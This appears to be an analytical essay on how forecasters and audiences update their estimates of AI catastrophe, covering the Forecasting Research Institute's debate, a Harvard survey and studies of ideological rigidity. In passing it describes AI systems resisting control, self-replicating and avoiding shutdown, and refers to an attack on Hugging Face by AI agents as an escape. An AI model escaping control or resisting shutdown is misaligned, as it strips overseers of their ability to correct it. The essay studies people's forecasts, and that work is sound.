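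People on both sides of the AI debate have been clearer about what they dismiss than about what would persuade them. Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence to perpetual motion, which implies that a controlled superintelligence would refute him, but that test would come very late. He took the attack on Hugging Face as confirmation of his 2012 work. It supports his view only to the extent that such an escape was less likely in a world where people do learn to control AI, and he would need to say how much less. LeCun has compared AI doom with an asteroid strike and with nuclear war, but we can't tell from either comparison what evidence would raise his estimate. Leike has gone further than either by naming the audit results that made him more optimistic about alignment.

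Barnett and colleagues say they lack specific evidence of hidden malicious motives. Their argument that developers can fix problems as they appear also depends on a long middle period in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but are too weak to take over. They accept that the argument would fail if AI jumped straight from being unable to resist control to being able to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an abrupt transition, after which every safety method has to work on the first try.

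Conditional forecasts could test this disagreement before any catastrophe. Each side could write down how likely it is, on its own view and on its opponents', that a fix developed for one generation of models will still work in the next, more capable one. Those forecasts would then determine how far the pessimists should lower their probability of catastrophe if fixes kept working in systems that could sometimes resist control, and how far the optimists should raise theirs if fixes kept failing.

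## What forecasters of AI risk did when given arguments and evidence

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 between eleven people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and eleven who were worried about one. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

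Measured in odds, both groups moved only a little, and by about the same amount. The sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.3. The sceptics' change looks much smaller in percentage points, because their median rose by 0.02 points while the concerned group's fell by 5.

### Two months of argument

The institute had already tried this on a larger scale in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) put it at 0.38%. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Critics offered several explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never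 properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months wasn't enough to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

The second project had fewer people and more time. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and all eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

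Both groups were forecasting the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for a million years.

By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, though they allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

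How much the groups converged depends on the scale. The gap between their medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only 8% on the log-odds scale, from about 2.5 steps to 2.3. It also depends on whether we compare means or medians, because the sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose.

The forecasts also depended on the period and outcomes in question. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included other bad outcomes, such as a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Most of these sceptics were nearly certain that AI wouldn't destroy humanity this century,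 which is a much narrower belief than being nearly certain that AI is safe.

### What individual people did

A group's median can stay still while its members move a lot. The project's report lists every participant's first and last forecasts with the reasons they gave, so we can work out how far each person moved. These are some of the larger or more interesting changes:

| Participant | Before | After | Change in odds | Reason |
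|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, concerned | 60% | 30% | divided by 3.5 | More public and expert attention to the risk |
| 1, concerned | 65% | 55% | divided by 1.5 | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| 6, concerned | 25% | 20% | divided by 1.3 | Reactions more serious than expected |
| 15, sceptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | multiplied by 2.8 | Danger while AI overtakes humans |
| 18, sceptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | multiplied by 2 | Mainly a closer reading of the definition |
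| 19, sceptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | divided by 5 | None for the fall |
| 21, sceptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | multiplied by 100 | Expected to revise upwards later |

Five of the eleven concerned participants did not change their forecasts. Only one of ten sceptics did not, excluding another whose forecast changed because of a typing error. The median change, ignoring direction, was 1.6 percentage points among the concerned participants and 0.09 among the ten sceptics. Measured in odds, the sceptics moved more, by a median factor of about 1.7 compared with 1.2 for the concerned participants. The sceptics' group median did not show this movement because five of them raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

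The sceptics' changes in forecast do not show that they were the more open-minded group. When a forecast is near zero, a small change of mood or a preference for rounder numbers can double it. Some of the sceptics' reasons also had little to do with AI. Participant 13 lowered a forecast to match an earlier calculation. Participant 19 cut theirs without explanation and later doubled it because most other people's were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds.

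Few people on either side said that an opponent's argument had moved them. GPT-4 had just come out when the project began, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were starting to react. Participant 1 moved some probability to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, which the definition didn't count, and didn't become much more hopeful about controlling AI. Participant 15 came closest to being persuaded by argument, after thinking about a period in which AIs would be gaining control over humans but wouldn't yet be clearly superior.

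Participant 21 moved furthest of all in odds, from one in 100 million to one in a million. During a call, this participant had wondered how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change the forecast. The answer was about 50%, and any change would almost certainly be upwards. The participant then realised that the current forecast might be too low, which is exactly what follows from the rule that today's credence is the average of tomorrow's, and raised it tenfold. For a tenfold rise to be the right correction, the later revision, if it came, would have to multiply the original forecast by about 19 on average. (Half a chance of 19 and half a chance of 1 average to 10.)

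The participant then raised the forecast tenfold a second time, using what they described as "frankly very little in the way of logic". The list of updates labels this change as a fall, but the participant describes removing a zero after the decimal point, which makes the number bigger.

One of the most extreme forecasters in the group also changed their forecast the most, at least in odds. No new fact about AI caused either change. The forecaster made the first after noticing an inconsistency, and the second seems to have come from little more than discomfort with a number that had so many zeros.

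### Measuring what a person expects to learn

The participants also spent much of the eight weeks looking for cruxes, events that might happen by 2030 and would change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants then estimated how likely each event was and what their P(doom) would be if it happened.

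To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used a measure called value of information. It starts from the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened, so a forecaster who was more confident in the right answer scores higher. The value of information is how much a person expects her log score on catastrophe to improve once she knows whether the crux event C has happened. If X is catastrophe, then:

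value of information = p(C) × D(p(X | C), p(X)) + p(not-C) × D(p(X | not-C), p(X))

Here D(q, p) is the average improvement from replacing an old credence p with a new credence q, judged from the point of view of someone who now believes q:

D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

If neither outcome would change a forecaster's credence, both values of D are zero and so is the value of information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a repository with the project's data and code, gives the example of Eve, who puts AI doom at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that certain AI-driven cyberattacks will happen by 2030, but her P(doom) would stay at 3% whether or not they did, so the question has no value for her.

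The most anyone can learn is whether X itself will happen. In base-10 logarithms this is worth 0.244 to someone at 25% and 0.0034 to someone at 0.1%, about 71 times less, because the person at 0.1% already thinks she knows. (It is worth just as little to someone at 99.9%.) Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also express each question's value as a share of this maximum. For the median concerned participant, the most valuable question captured 5.3% of the maximum, and for the median sceptic 9.5%. They illustrate roughly what those shares mean with two invented people:

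| | Concerned person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the crux event | 20% | 20% |
| Credence if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Credence if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Change if it happens, in points | −18.8 | +2.4 |
| Change if it happens, in odds | divided by 5.0 | multiplied by 3.5 |
| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

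If the event happens, the concerned person's forecast moves eight times as many percentage points as the sceptic's, but their odds change by factors of 5 and 3.5, which isn't a large difference. The sceptic expects to learn less in total than the concerned person, but to resolve a larger share of her remaining uncertainty.

These numbers make everyone look a little more responsive to evidence than they are, because each participant's best question is the best of more than thirty. The invented sceptic also starts at 1%, ten times the real group's median. The real sceptics seem much less responsive on a typical question. For the median sceptic, about half of the 37 questions had zero value, compared with seven for the median concerned participant. Some of those zeros may be due to rounding, since participants were supposed to spend only about ten minutes on most questions, and a person at 0.1%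 might not bother to write 0.11%.

The measure also can't show whether people are consistent. Participants never stated what they would believe if an event didn't happen. The researchers calculated that from the other three numbers by assuming that the two possible later credences average to the present one, so someone whose real expectations broke that rule would still have looked consistent.

### What they said would change their minds

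Each group put the most weight on the views of people like themselves. The most valuable question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved. If that happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but this question had no value for the median sceptic.

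This is sensible up to a point, because well-informed people who change their minds have probably seen something important. But if everyone in a group waits for everyone else, the group could keep the same view for a long time, even though each member, asked separately, would gladly change it. You couldn't detect this problem from any individual forecast.

Both groups would listen to their peers, but otherwise they would respond to different evidence. The concerned participants cared about progress in alignment. If people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed on a solution that should work in principle, as judged by experts the concerned side had chosen, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, a factor of about 16 in odds. The median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, whether the conclusion was good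 news or bad, and wanted demonstrations.

Even a demonstration of AI's dangers would have to be dramatic to change sceptics' forecasts much. One question described two AI disasters within three years, the first killing at least 10,000 people or costing at least $1 billion, and the second killing at least 100,000 or costing at least $10 billion. The median sceptic thought this had about a 0.2% chance of happening by 2030, and would raise their probability of an AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if it did.

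Given these disasters, the sceptics' odds of catastrophe were 13 times higher, more than a full step on the line. Many readers will still find it absurd to be 98.7% sure of avoiding catastrophe after AI has killed 100,000 people, but the second disaster could meet the definition through financial damage alone. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people. Their median chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period this century was 1%, ten times their figure for an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%, so most of the disagreement wasn't about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

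### The dangerous-capabilities question

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would bring sceptics and concerned participants together. The best one was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group will conclude that the most advanced models can plan their own replication, acquire resources effectively and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In 49 of the 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, some version of this question would reduce their disagreement more than any other question.

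The median sceptic put the chance of a yes at 1% and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if the answer was yes. The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 25% and would lower their estimate to about 22.8% if the answer was no, because several more years would have passed without these abilities appearing. Most of the expected agreement comes from a no, because both sides think that answer more likely.

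The answer is expected to reduce disagreement only slightly. In the researchers' main example, Blake, a sceptic, starts at 0.20% and Yael, who is concerned, starts at 22.9%. If METR finds the abilities, Blake moves to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which widens the gap. If it doesn't, Blake moves to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%. Averaged over the two cases, the 22.7-point gap between them shrinks by about one point.

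A low forecast of AI catastrophe tells us little about how the forecaster would respond to evidence. One forecaster, given the alias Blake, would multiply the odds of catastrophe by only 1.1 on learning that AI systems can copy themselves and resist shutdown. The median sceptic, whose starting forecast was half of Blake's, would multiply them by 10.

Participants disagreed about whether a yes would make them more or less worried. Some concerned participants said it would make them less worried, because it would mean that testers had caught the danger early. James, a sceptic, thought the three abilities might exist only in a weak form that technically counted, and that finding them would lead people to work harder on safety. Alex Lawsen, who commented on the report, suggested more generally that people may be forecasting different events under the same description. Someone who already thinks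 AI is dangerous may imagine an alarming yes, such as a system resisting a government that is trying to turn it off, while a sceptic may imagine a yes that barely meets the criteria.

The question doesn't close until 31 December 2030. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted, but it isn't enough to resolve the question as yes, because METR or a similar group would have to conclude that models have all three abilities. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post also found one criterion ambiguous. On one reading, it would be much harder to meet than the others, because moving a frontier model built for specialised hardware would take a team of human engineers.

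### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, an audience at Harvard had about an hour with the arguments, compared with eight weeks for the sceptics and their opponents. Nate Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked their own. People answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 who came, whose two surveys could be matched.

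For the main question, 89 people twice estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Of these, 54 (61%) gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

How much people already knew made a clear difference:

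| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Eight of the ten experts kept their estimates the same, and the other two lowered theirs. An argument someone has known for years isn't new evidence, however well it is presented, and people who have already taken it into account shouldn't change their estimates when they hear it again. So the eight weren't necessarily being rigid. The two who lowered their estimates may have heard something new in Kestin's counterarguments, as he and Soares suggest, but two people are too few to tell.

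A person's starting estimate didn't significantly predict whether they would shift, but this is weak evidence that people with extreme views moved as readily as everyone else, because the survey could barely detect movement at the extremes. It offered seven ranges, and the highest was "above 95%". Someone who went from 99.9% to 96% would have divided her odds of catastrophe by about 42 and still ticked the same box. Her odds would have to fall by a factor of more than 50 to register as a change, while someone at 50% would only need a factor of 1.5 to drop below 40%. The speaker was arguing for a higher estimate, but she couldn't register a rise because she was already in the top range.

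The audience was also unusual. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a very similar question that left out the assumption about unimpeded companies. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker afterwards, even anonymously. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper.

Kestin and Soares say the data favour a tendency to move upwards by 3,734 to 1. They compare the hypothesis that each of the 35 people who changed their answers was equally likely to go up or down with the hypothesis that each had a 29 in 35 chance of going up, the proportion observed. Nobody could have picked 29 in 35 beforehand, and because it fits the data best, 3,734 is the most the data could favour any rival to an even split. If we instead treat every possible chance of going up as equally likely, the Bayes factor is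 about 590. That is still strong evidence that the talk tended to raise estimates, but it doesn't show whether people were right to raise them.

Many of those who changed their estimates should perhaps have expected to. Someone who expects hearing Soares to make them more worried ought to be more worried already. Newcomers have a good excuse, since they couldn't know how strong his case was until they heard it. People with moderate familiarity, whose average estimate rose by 10 points, have less of an excuse.

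Confidence rose along with the estimates. The share of people who called themselves very or completely confident went from 17% to 28%. The survey described complete confidence as a "firm, unchangeable view". Some people became more confident in estimates they hadn't changed. An hour of discussion may therefore have made some of the audience less likely to change their minds later, and a survey that asked only for probabilities would not have shown this.

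### Extreme politics

There is much more evidence on whether political extremists are rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies with 6,181 people in the United States. The researchers had published conflicting theories about who is most rigid, so they began by listing 44 ways psychologists had measured rigidity. They all accepted only one, which was how far people update a belief when they see evidence for it.

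People with more extreme ideologies updated slightly less. In the first study this held only for general political extremism, and in the second also for extreme views on social and economic issues. Bowes and colleagues describe the effects as very small and only partly consistent, and warn against broad claims that ideology and updating are strongly linked.

These studies tested ideological extremity, which is different from assigning an extreme probability. A committed socialist can be unsure whether the economy does better under Democratic presidents, and a centrist can be certain that it does. The results give at most a weak reason to expect that people who see AI doom as part of a wider ideology will update a little less than others. They don't support the common assumption that anyone with an extreme view has stopped responding to evidence.

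The lack of convergence in the AI project is not unusual for this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". One objected to the question, arguing that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

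### The missing pessimists

We know a fair amount about how sceptics near zero respond to argument, but very little about how people near 100% do. The Forecasting Research Institute's project included people who put the risk at one in a million or less, but its most pessimistic participant started at 65%. On the log-odds line, that is about a quarter of a step from even odds, while 99.9% is three steps away. People who were nearly certain of doom could take part at Harvard, but they were grouped with everyone above 95%.

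People at the two ends of the scale may respond to evidence differently, even though the arithmetic is the same. The clearest pattern among the concerned participants was that they became more hopeful as governments and the public started paying attention. That attention can't lower the estimate of a forecaster like Yampolskiy, whose 99% already assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. It couldn't lower estimates in the Harvard survey either, because the survey told people to assume that companies would face little interference.

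The good news that would most reassure the concerned group is an agreed solution to the alignment problem, which would divide the median participant's odds of catastrophe by 16. If a pessimist who was 99.9% sure of catastrophe reacted just as strongly, she would still be 98.4% sure.

So far, the evidence about people who are nearly certain of catastrophe comes mostly from interviews, such as the one in which Yampolskiy defended his 99% estimate. Leike has grown more optimistic about alignment, but his earlier range for the probability of catastrophe went only up to 90%.

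Survey researchers could learn more by asking pessimists to state humanity's chance of survival as one in some number, and asking again after each major incident or advance in alignment. A change from one in 1,000 to one in 100 would then be easy to see.
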